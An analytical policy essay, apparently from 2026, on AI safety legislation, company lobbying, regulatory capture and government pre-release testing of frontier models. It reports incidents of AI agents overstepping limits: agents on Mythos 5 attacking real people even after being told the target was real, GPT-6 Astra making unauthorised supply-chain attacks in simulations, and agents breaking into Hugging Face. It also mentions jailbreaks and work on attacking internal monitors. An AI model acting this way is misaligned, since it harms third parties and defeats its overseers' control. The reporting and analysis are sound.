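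One of the four bills, SB 813, lets California designate independent organisations to assess AI systems, though developers don't have to use them. Newsom signed SB 813 and another of the bills on the day of OpenAI's announcement, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. OpenAI's support therefore came too late to help either bill through the legislature. Lehane also wrote that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53, which is hard to reconcile with its lobbying in 2025 unless he meant support after the bill became law.

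Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, instead proposed an industry standards body in July 2026. Lehane called his ideas thoughtful. Such a body could write technical standards faster than Congress, but its effect on competition would depend on who had a vote and whether companies outside it had to comply.

| Measure | Support | Opposition or requests for changes |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed 2024) | Anthropic, cautiously, after amendments | OpenAI, Google and Meta |
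| Ten-year ban on state AI rules (removed from a federal bill, 2025) | | Anthropic |
| SB 53, California (2025) | Anthropic before passage; OpenAI later | OpenAI before passage |
| RAISE Act, New York (2025) | OpenAI and Anthropic, once amended | |
| SB 315, Illinois (2026) | OpenAI | |
| SB 813, California (2026) | OpenAI, on the day of signing | |
| Federal preemption | Google; OpenAI | Anthropic, unless the federal law is strong |

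Anthropic has been the more consistent of the two companies that now ask for binding rules. OpenAI moved from supporting voluntary testing in early 2025 to supporting mandatory evaluation in 2026, although it has wanted preemption throughout.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic's draft AI safety bill became public in October 2026. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* relayed a Politico report that the company's representatives had been showing it to members of Congress. The bill would require developers to test frontier models, disclose what they find and submit to periodic evaluation by outside organisations registered with the Commerce Department.

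The government could block only models that posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. An evaluator who found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. No other part of the government could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use.

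Anthropic has an obvious interest in that last restriction. Under the draft, officials would have needed to convince a judge before they blocked its models in June 2026, and the judge would have applied a test that Anthropic wrote. There are still good reasons to involve a judge, since an administration could otherwise use a safety power to punish a company it dislikes, and Anthropic had been fighting with the current one.

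The draft would also override state and local rules on risk disclosures, outside audits and incident reports, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. In its Advanced AI Framework, published in June, Anthropic (2026) said Congress should not preempt state law unless the federal regime "meets or exceeds the strongest measures" in the framework. One option in the framework would have let the government act when a developer skipped a required evaluation or when its models posed a "significant risk" of catastrophe. The draft is narrower because it requires imminent harm.

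A spokesperson said the bill represents the framework's proposals. In Anthropic's defense, the framework presented its ideas for blocking models as a range of options, including enforcement through the courts. Still, the company seems to have chosen one of the milder options while keeping preemption.

### Lobbying and election spending

Nvidia reported spending $2.15 million on federal lobbying from July to September 2026, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Each figure was a record for the company.

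These sums add up to $5.79 million, whereas the Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) put the total at about $7.5 million. Infobae attributes the gap to accounting, since Nvidia used the tax code's definition of lobbying and the other two companies used the lobbying law's. The different definitions prevent exact comparisons between the companies, but they don't explain why one total is so much higher. The trend is clearer, as the watchdog calculated that the three companies' spending had risen by nearly 60% in a year.

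Anthropic's lobbying has grown especially fast. The company first registered to lobby in 2023 and spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter of that year, when Meta spent $5.1 million and Google $3 million, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). Google still regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026). But larger companies lobby on many subjects besides AI, so their totals are a poor measure of how hard they fight any one safety bill.

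OpenAI's filing listed cybersecurity evaluations of frontier models, systems for safety oversight, and antitrust protection for companies that share information with competitors. The bodies it contacted included the Commerce Department, which houses the centre that tests its models. A filing doesn't show what the lobbyists asked for. PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) quotes Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, as saying that AI companies' lobbying had been "as much about deterring regulation" as about winning government support.

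Far more money goes into elections. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a group that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't give to candidates or coordinate with them. *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) reports that Leading the Future had raised more than $100 million by late 2025 to oppose state AI rules and support friendly candidates. Its donors included Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. An affiliated group announced a $10 million advertising campaign for a single federal law that would preempt state rules. Meta started two super PACs, one of which pledged "tens of millions" of dollars.

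Leading the Future's first announced target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. OpenAI now lists that law among those it has supported, yet its president, Greg Brockman, helped fund the campaign against Bores. Brockman gave his own money, not OpenAI's, but that may not reassure legislators who are considering sponsoring similar bills.

Most of the political money is probably on the side of no regulation, but some of it supports regulation. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the non-profit Alliance for Secure AI Action, therefore seems to exaggerate when he says that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

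### Who bears the cost

A fixed compliance cost is a heavier burden for a small company than for a large one. Suppose a law requires every AI developer to pay for a yearly audit that costs $5 million. The audit would cost 0.01% of revenue for a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue and 10% for one with $50 million. A large developer could support this law in the hope that the audit would ruin its smaller competitors.

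If the law covers only companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, as the California and Illinois laws do, the small developer pays nothing and gains a slight advantage over the large one. The burden is heaviest for a company that has just reached $500 million, which pays 1% of its revenue, a hundred times the large developer's share. The threshold therefore protects start-ups but leaves mid-sized challengers at some disadvantage. Paying 1% is unlikely to put such a company out of business, but real compliance costs could be much higher than the price of an audit.

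Revenue is also an imperfect measure of a company's resources, since a start-up can raise billions before it sells anything. Anthropic proposed covering developers that use more than a set amount of computing power in training and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. In the example, a company with no revenue and a $1 billion research budget would pay 0.5% of that budget for its audit, which seems affordable. Without the spending threshold, a well-funded newcomer could build a dangerous model outside the rules.

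OpenAI's proposals are less clear on this point. Lehane wants rules based on what models can do, but also wants them to apply only to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier. These aims are compatible as long as only rich companies can build the most capable models. If training gets cheaper, a small developer could cross a capability threshold, and lawmakers would have to decide whether to exempt it despite the danger its model poses.

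A duty to publish safety frameworks costs little for companies that already publish them, so the extra burden falls on large developers that don't. Monitoring models during training is more expensive. OpenAI said that its own new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control company AI Squared, told Fortune that such requirements would push more costs onto "smaller upstarts" if lawmakers eventually extended them beyond the largest companies. How much this would disadvantage smaller companies depends on the kind of cost. Every developer may need a similar team to design a monitoring system, which favours large firms, but the computing cost of running it should grow with the amount of training.

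Mandatory testing before release affects developers mainly by delaying them. OpenAI's blueprint would limit the delay by setting a deadline and allowing a company to release its model without penalty if CAISI missed it. If CAISI had too few staff to finish on time, the public would bear the risk. The blueprint would also stop federal agencies from using frontier systems that had not passed through a recognised evaluation. This could shut out competitors who had trouble getting one, particularly if CAISI had a long queue.

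Federal preemption of state laws saves money for companies of every size, because they need to follow only one set of rules. But residents of states with stricter laws are less protected if the federal law is weaker. Protection from antitrust law is harder to judge. Developers may need it to warn each other about a dangerous flaw, but the same conversations could harm customers if they made it easier for developers to agree on prices or release dates.

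### Open-weight and Chinese models

An audit adds a cost to a model that can stay on the market, but a ban on open-weight models removes them, however small their developers. A revenue threshold does not protect the people who use those models. Companies that sell only closed models bear none of the cost of a ban and may gain their competitors' customers.

*AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, a Tom's Hardware article, cites a Mozilla report estimating that open models were only a little over four months behind the leading closed American ones. Open models are often cheaper to use, and many come from China. The article also cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic had both been warning American policymakers about powerful Chinese open-weight models.

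They have safety reasons as well. A developer cannot recall an open model once people have copied it, and users can remove the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. Catherine Flick, who teaches ethics and games technology at the University of Staffordshire, told Tom's Hardware that the harm from these altered models outweighs their value to researchers. But the danger depends on what a model can do, not on where its developer is based. A general rule against Chinese models would remove many harmless products and would not restrict an equally capable American model.

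OpenAI has publicly rejected a broad limit on open-weight models. Lehane wrote that frontier safety policy should not become "open-weights policy by another name", and noted that OpenAI had signed a letter supporting American open models. This makes it harder to accuse the company of wanting to ban all open competitors, although it could support American open models and still favor restrictions on Chinese ones.

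### The critics' case and the replies

David Sacks has made the accusation most forcefully. In October 2025, while he was the White House's AI adviser, he said that Anthropic was using fear to pursue regulatory capture and was damaging start-ups. He has since dismissed calls for a slowdown as the work of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Sacks invests in start-ups, so he also has an interest in this argument, but he could still be right about the effect of fixed costs.

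Max von Thun, who directs the European branch of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, told Tom's Hardware that many of the companies' safety concerns are "very genuinely held". But he worries that companies with few other defences against cheaper competitors will end up deciding which risks are acceptable and who may compete. He warned against letting them form a "safety cartel".

A third argument is that safety warnings help AI companies attract investors. OpenAI and Anthropic are both preparing to sell shares to the public. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, said that the companies can use safety to present themselves as the best bet for investors and to build "a wall or a moat" against smaller rivals, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*. This argument holds even if no bill passes, because the warnings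 themselves attract attention and capital. But the warnings could also put investors off, because a company that says its product may be catastrophic, and that the government should be able to stop its release, is describing a serious financial risk.

Defenders reply that some companies wanted rules before they had much of a market to protect. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company had been calling for regulation for several years, and it cautiously supported SB 1047 in 2024, when it was far smaller. This is decent evidence of sincerity, though a start-up that expects to become large may want rules that will protect it later. The defence is much weaker for OpenAI, which was still resisting mandatory rules in 2025. Transformer took OpenAI's stance that year as proof that companies had not talked up AI risk to protect themselves from competitors. OpenAI's reversal in 2026 weakens that argument.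 The company may have changed its mind because its agents broke into Hugging Face, or it may have wanted to repair its reputation afterwards, and the timing fits both explanations.

A better reply is that the rules would first bind the companies asking for them. With a $500 million threshold, most start-ups face no direct cost. Kimura's concern about future extensions is fair, but it supports keeping the threshold rather than rejecting the law. The companies asking for these rules have also generally asked for small developers to be exempt, which would make little sense if they were trying to harm those developers.

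Opposition from other large companies is also evidence against the simple version of the critics' theory, that safety rules benefit big technology companies. If they did, Meta would have little reason to spend tens of millions of dollars supporting candidates who oppose such rules. But large companies can have different interests. A rule that suits Anthropic, which already publishes detailed safety reports, may be expensive for a competitor that would have to start publishing them.

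This last case shows a limit of the theory of raising rivals' costs. If one developer pays for careful testing and another skips it, a law that makes both test will raise the careless developer's costs and help the careful one, as a good safety law should. In 2025 Amodei argued that companies' reasons to disclose risks voluntarily could weaken as models became more powerful, and that legal incentives might then be necessary. So a rival's higher costs are not enough to show that a rule is bad. It matters more whether the costs fall on those who create the danger, and whether a cheaper rule could reduce that danger just as well.

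A company's motive does not determine whether its proposal is good. Kimura thought that stronger rules might give OpenAI an advantage and also be necessary. Motive still affects how closely lawmakers should check the details, especially when few outsiders understand the technology.

People disagree about how much of the drafting of safety rules to leave to AI companies. Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project, which monitors corporate influence on government, wants officials to collect information from the companies but treat them as "the subjects of regulation, rather than its author", according to Chalfant (2026), in *Debatable*. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, replied that governments are so far behind in expertise that rules written without the industry might not work. Both can be right, since officials can ask a company how a test works without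 letting it choose the pass mark.

### The charge that the rules are too weak

Other critics think the companies are asking for too little. Charlie Bullock of the think tank Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft bill "pretty reasonable" and better than what other frontier developers had offered, but "weaker" than the FRONTIER AI Act, a competing House bill. The House bill would require large developers to be assessed every six months by licensed independent organisations, according to Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*.

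The word "imminent" could cause the most trouble in Anthropic's draft. An evaluator might find that a model gives a beginner substantial help with a biological weapon, but know of nobody trying to build one. A court could reasonably rule that this risk is not imminent, and by the time a plot came to light, the model might have been in use for months. Anthropic may intend a broader meaning, but a judge would have to go by the text.

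A different weakness of OpenAI's blueprint is that the government could not block a model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the blueprint's most important requirements, including evaluations and audits, depend on methods that do not yet exist. If Congress passed them together with preemption, states could lose their powers years before the federal system worked. Congress could avoid this by delaying preemption until the federal tests were ready.

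Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns and now runs an advocacy group, suspects that the companies' talk about regulation serves to "dissipate and redirect" the political will to address the danger. His view that the companies want too little regulation conflicts with Sacks's view that they want too much. But a rule can be weak on safety and still help the companies that back it, particularly if it replaces stricter state laws. The bills so far suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic have more to gain from a light national standard than from burdening start-ups, which their proposals mostly exempt.

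Outsiders may find it hard to check whether the next federal bill would benefit the companies asking for regulation. Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune have been working on AI safety legislation, and Semafor reported that frontier developers and advocacy groups were already commenting on a draft that the public had not seen.

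## How early access creates influence in both directions

A developer that gives officials an unreleased model can influence what they learn about it, and therefore what they think the law should require. Officials can also influence the developer, because they may be able to delay a launch or limit who can buy the model.

### What the developer knows

A developer observes its model over months of training, while government testers may have access for only a few weeks. The testers can run their own experiments, but they have to rely on the company's account of much else, such as how earlier versions behaved.

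In October 2026 UK AISI published a critical analysis of how Anthropic's model Mythos 5 behaved in one of its tests. Anthropic replied that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. The public has no way to check such claims, but UK AISI may be able to judge them, because its list of publications includes work on attacking the internal monitors of frontier companies.

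If a developer misused this advantage, its own test results would differ from what it told the testers. Suppose a company found in March that its model could help someone make a nerve agent, and government testers who didn't know this reported in April that they had found no such ability. The company's internal report would reveal the omission. No case like this involving a government tester appears to be public, but that is weak reassurance because outsiders seldom see a company's internal reports.

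### Version, time and scope

Developers sometimes supply the versions that testers need. UK AISI ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra with their safeguards disabled, and both broke into a well-defended simulated company network in every run they completed, as Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reported.

GPT-6 Astra's median time for these runs was 42.6 hours, so ten runs one after another would take almost 18 of the 30 days that Executive Order 14409 allows. Testers can do many runs at once if they have enough computing power, but that may come from the developer too. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) promised a "significant compute allocation" to support government testing and research. AISI has found that an agent (a model that works through a task on its own) can appear more or less capable depending on how much computing power testers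 let it use. A developer could therefore provide the right model and still get a reassuring result by limiting the testers' computing power.

The access agreement, dated logs and the exact identifier of each model version would show what access testers had. Companies' public statements tend to be vaguer. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and the company's own teams tested Fable's safeguards for "thousands of hours in total". This total doesn't show how many hours of testing the government testers did.

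### Review before publication

A company that sees a tester's report before publication can correct factual mistakes and point out details that would help an attacker. But it could also ask for softer wording or delay the report until after launch. NIST's public summary of its agreements doesn't make clear how much say developers have over these reports.

The full agreements would settle this, and drafts with the company's comments would show what it had changed. Publication dates are much weaker evidence. UK AISI released its findings on Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). UK AISI's December results on GPT-6.2 Astra came about two weeks after the model's release, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*, but those results may simply have taken longer to produce.

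UK AISI and Anthropic both published analyses of the same Mythos 5 incident on 23 October. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, calls the work a joint review but describes separate analyses. The shared date suggests that they at least agreed on when to publish, but it doesn't show that Anthropic changed anything UK AISI wrote.

### Refusing the next model

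A developer that dislikes a testing institute's report can withhold its next model from the institute. It may not need to threaten this, because a tester who expects her institute to lose access over a harsh report may soften the report on her own. Evidence of such softening would be hard to find, except perhaps in internal emails or by comparing early and late drafts.

In August 2026, UK AISI published an unflattering report about agents running on Mythos 5 and other models. On 1 September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without letting the institute test it. The timing looks suspicious at first. The institute had never before missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

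Anthropic was probably not retaliating against the institute, however. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reported that Anthropic told the institute no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relayed a Financial Times report that comparable American organisations did get access. This pattern fits a restriction based on nationality better than retaliation, and later reports of a White House request also support that explanation. No public evidence shows that Anthropic was punishing the institute.

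### Which risks get tested

Developers also help to decide what counts as a serious problem. In June, Anthropic offered to supply tests and tools "that the government can apply across the field", and proposed four criteria for scoring a jailbreak:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond what existing tools can do
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn it into a real attack
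- how easily someone else could find it

Anthropic was drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. Anthropic had just spent more than two weeks arguing that the jailbreak that led the government to block Fable 5 was minor, because much weaker models could find the same software flaws. If Anthropic's account is accurate, that jailbreak would score low on the scale's first criterion.

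This criterion is still reasonable, since it makes little sense to recall a product for something that people can easily get elsewhere. But because the scale compares a model with existing tools, the baseline rises whenever a developer releases a more capable model. The same jailbreak could therefore score lower next year while remaining just as useful to a criminal. Officials who adopted the scale would have to decide whether they wanted this.

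Records of which tests officials considered and dropped, and who suggested the ones they kept, would show how far companies set the agenda. UK AISI has published work on flattery by chatbots, political persuasion and whether models would sabotage safety research, as well as on hacking and biology. That range is evidence against the idea that companies have narrowed its work to subjects that suit them. At the American centre, the Commerce Secretary narrowed the focus.

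### Citing government tests

When Fable 5 returned to the market, Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested its old and new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". In the same post, Anthropic told customers when they could use the product again and called for rules "codified in strong regulation". The government testers' good opinion therefore helped Anthropic sell the model and present itself to lawmakers as responsible.

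The opinion may be accurate, but Anthropic paraphrased the researchers, and its post does not describe the attacks they tried or the weaknesses they found. A full report from the centre would let readers compare its findings with the company's summary. Anthropic had also cited government testing on 12 June, when it was disputing the government's decision to restrict the model.

Governments also like to cite their access. In a House of Lords debate on 16 June, a minister said that UK AISI was "one of only a handful of organisations" to see Mythos and Fable before release, and offered this as a sign that Britain was not a bystander in AI security (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A government that takes pride in its access has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies, and UK AISI is part of that government.

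### The directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government showed in June that it could restrict access to a developer's models at short notice. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of cybersecurity partners. On 12 June, a Commerce Department directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, from both models. The directive was issued under export controls, the federal rules on sharing sensitive technology with foreigners.

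Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. The company said the letter contained no specific details of the national security concern and that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. Anthropic had let the US government test Fable's safeguards before launch, but this evidently did not protect the company.

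On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that "certain trusted partners" could use Mythos 5 again, according to Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models* (2026). Four days later he lifted the export controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable. In return Anthropic made promises that covered future models. Lutnick said the company had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases for Mythos, Fable, and future models", as Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* reported. On the day the controls ended, Anthropic also offered officials earlier access, staff to work beside their testers, and its reports on malicious users before publication.

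Anthropic also trained a new classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers) to block the technique that Amazon's researchers had found. The company said the classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless requests from programmers more often. Anthropic still maintained that the technique was not very dangerous, because every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. The change looks like a concession to get Fable back on sale, though a cautious company might have made it unprompted.

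These facts do not prove that officials overreacted. Much of the public detail about the jailbreak comes from Anthropic, which had a strong incentive to play it down, and the government has published little to support its position.

Lutnick said that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (2026). Ten days before the export-control directive, Trump had signed an order that declined to authorise mandatory licences for new models. The directive did not formally contradict that order, because export controls come from other laws, but its effect on Anthropic was much like that of a licence requirement. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the episode a major change in how the United States controls frontier AI and criticised the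 government's repeated changes of mind.

### GPT-5.6 and the choice of customers

While Anthropic's models were restricted, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small number of government-approved partners. OpenAI did so and delayed the full public launch, but said it didn't "believe this kind of government access process should become the long-term default", according to Gold. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but that he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

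Altman's distinction between testing a model and approving its first customers is useful. Testing teaches an agency about the model's dangers, while approving customers also lets it affect how much money the model earns and which banks, hospitals or security firms get a head start over their competitors. Executive Order 14409 gives agencies a lasting role in approving customers, because they help choose the trusted partners for a covered model.

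Officials might use their role in choosing partners to favour companies with connections in the White House. A public list showing who proposed each partner and why would make favouritism by officials or developers easier to spot.

### The supply-chain designation

Anthropic's longest dispute with the government began over a $200 million contract with the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War. Anthropic refused to allow its Claude models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, and it rejected the department's demand for "all lawful use".

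On 3 March 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth formally found that Claude posed a "significant supply chain risk". His department ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in work for the department, according to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two laws. In August a federal court in California set aside the designation made under one of those laws. It found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out about AI policy, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains.

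On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk under the other law. The majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of defence work but does not bar Anthropic from working with the rest of the government. Anthropic had challenged the ruling by mid-November.

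Both rulings affect companies that advocate rules and share models, although the dispute was not about testing. The California court found that officials had punished a developer for its public advocacy, which gives other developers a reason to be careful about what they say. The Washington court accepted that restrictions a company trains into its model can count as a supply-chain risk. *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, in The National Law Review, suggests that the government could use the same power against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its needs. Developers commonly make models safer by training them to refuse dangerous tasks, so a company that wants defence contracts now has to consider which refusals the department will tolerate.

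### How voluntary the access is

Early access to American models is still voluntary in law, and no statute penalises a developer for refusing it.

A developer deciding last summer whether to join the June framework had just seen the government take a competitor's best models off the market without notice, and had seen OpenAI limit a launch on request. A company in that position might agree to nearly anything that officials described as a favour.

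But the government took none of these steps in response to a company refusing a test. Anthropic had worked with federal testers for nearly two years when the directive arrived. The June events therefore show that cooperation offers limited protection, but not what would happen to a developer that refused testing. Anthropic also said no to the Pentagon, sued twice, won once and stayed in business, while OpenAI publicly criticised the government's process without any known penalty. Both companies are rich enough to resist, but a smaller developer with one important model might not survive three weeks without it.

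Some government pressure on companies may improve safety, because it can get testers better access than a company would offer voluntarily. But it also makes the companies' policy advice harder to interpret. On the night of the directive, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic may believe this system is best for everyone, but it would also want such a law if it only wanted to avoid another directive like the one on 12 June.

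### The request to test before the UK

In September, the American government's influence over developers reduced a British tester's access to their models. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to withhold their new models from UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

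Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reports that a senior American official said the government wanted to secure US systems before America's partners got the models, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". One sensible reason for such a policy is that a model that is very good at hacking could expose weaknesses in American networks. But UK AISI had tested earlier models before release, so either the policy was newer than the official suggested or American testers had previously gone first without delaying the British.

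The companies' responses are only partly known. Anthropic had already kept Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI, and Mint reported that the company appeared to have followed the request. OpenAI had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before release, but declined to comment on the request. British ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access beyond Mythos 5.1.

The White House changed its mind within weeks. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that American developers could again give UK AISI early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026) notes that the reversal followed behind-the-scenes lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Butcher writes that the White House had "ordered" the companies to stop sharing models. Most other reports describe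 a request, though the companies may have seen little difference after the events of June.

On 12 October Narayan confirmed that UK AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not name every model, so it is unclear whether the institute ever got access to Mythos 5.1. OpenAI, at least, continued to cooperate and said in December that UK AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra.

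The interruption happened despite UK AISI's money and reputation. It has £360 million of government funding, whereas its American counterpart was due to receive about $10 million this year, according to The Star. In the spring it was the only government body outside the United States with access to Mythos Preview. But its access depended on voluntary agreements with the companies, which it could not enforce when another government put pressure on them. Narayan seemed to recognise this when he announced the good news, telling reporters that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

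Other countries had noticed the problem by July, when delegates at a meeting of national AI safety institutes in Seoul asked for earlier access to relevant US government information ahead of restrictions like those on Mythos, according to Yoo (2026) in *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says*.

### UK AISI's unfavourable findings

UK AISI has several times embarrassed two of the companies that supply it with models, which suggests that dependence on developers has not made its testers timid.

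In August AISI disclosed that agents had taken unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of one of its own cybersecurity tests. The agents had a security puzzle to solve. Most of this behaviour came from an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5, though OpenAI's models were also involved, Scientific American reported.

On 28 September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. These attacks tamper with software that other people rely on. In October it returned to the August incident and reported that Mythos 5 kept attacking even after researchers told the model that its target was a real person.

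The August report is weaker evidence of the institute's independence than it may seem. The incident was partly the institute's own failure, since its test had let agents reach real people, and keeping that secret would have been very hard to justify. Publishing the report showed honesty about its mistakes, but even a tester eager to please Anthropic might have had to publish.

The September finding is better evidence. It came from simulations that harmed nobody, so UK AISI could have delayed publishing it or left it out of a longer report with little risk of discovery. Instead, UK AISI named the model in the headline, four days after news of the White House request had put the institute's access in doubt. OpenAI then let the institute test another model before release, which suggests that a developer can accept criticism and keep cooperating.

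A sceptic could reply that outsiders see only the findings the institute publishes, so they cannot tell how many reports it has dropped. A public register of every evaluation the institute starts, with either the result or the reason for withholding it, would address this objection.

The kind of bad news a tester publishes also matters. A finding that a model is extremely good at hacking is alarming, but it also advertises the model's capability and may help a developer that is asking for regulation of powerful models. Findings that a model ignores warnings and attacks strangers are harder to turn into advertising. A report before launch that a company's safeguards don't work as it claims would be harder still for the company. UK AISI came close to this in February, when it published an automated method for producing jailbreaks that work broadly against even the best-defended systems.

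UK AISI's record is therefore good evidence that it can criticise its suppliers in public, but not that it is independent of ministers. According to TRT Haber, the institute shared its December findings on OpenAI's models with the prime minister before he called for a clear limit to keep AI under human control, and published them the day after he spoke. It is proper for a government agency to brief the prime minister, and the results may have been ready that week anyway. But if ministers can choose when findings appear, a developer could lobby them instead of the testers to influence the timing.

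## What regulatory capture means and what would prove it

In October 2025 David Sacks accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture. Seven months later, by several accounts, he persuaded Trump to weaken an order on testing frontier models, and his critics could have accused him of the same thing. Regulatory capture happens when an industry, through its own actions, turns regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's. It is therefore not enough for an accuser to prove that a rule suits a company or that the company had influence with the people who wrote it.

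### The economic theories

People suspected that regulators would come to serve the industries they supervise before scholars had a theory of capture. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal body that supervised railroads. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal", and that it would lean further towards the railroads' view as it aged. Scholars have often quoted the letter as evidence of early capture, but *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) points out that it proves only what one interested observer expected to happen.

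University of Chicago economist George Stigler gave the idea its best-known form in 1971, arguing that an industry usually obtains its own regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Governments can help an industry in ways that no firm can, such as by keeping out newcomers or holding up prices, and politicians need votes and money. Suppose a rule costs 50 million consumers $2 each and gives five companies $20 million each. Each company would willingly spend a few million dollars to get the rule, while hardly any consumer would spend an afternoon fighting a $2 loss. Stigler's evidence included state limits on truck weights in the 1930s, which tended to be stricter where trucks were a bigger threat to the railroads.

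In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) applies Stigler's thesis to AI and expects the largest technology companies to shape the rules meant to constrain them. He concludes that lawmakers should mostly rely on general law, such as fraud law, and pass few AI-specific statutes.

Stigler's account leaves unclear why regulated companies so often get less than they want. Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, offered an answer in 1976. In his model, a politician wants support from both consumers and companies, so she raises a regulated price until a further small rise would lose her as much support from consumers as it would gain her from the industry. The price ends up above the competitive level but below what a monopolist would charge. If Peltzman is right, an industry usually gets part of what it asks for, so a compromise doesn't prove that it had little influence.

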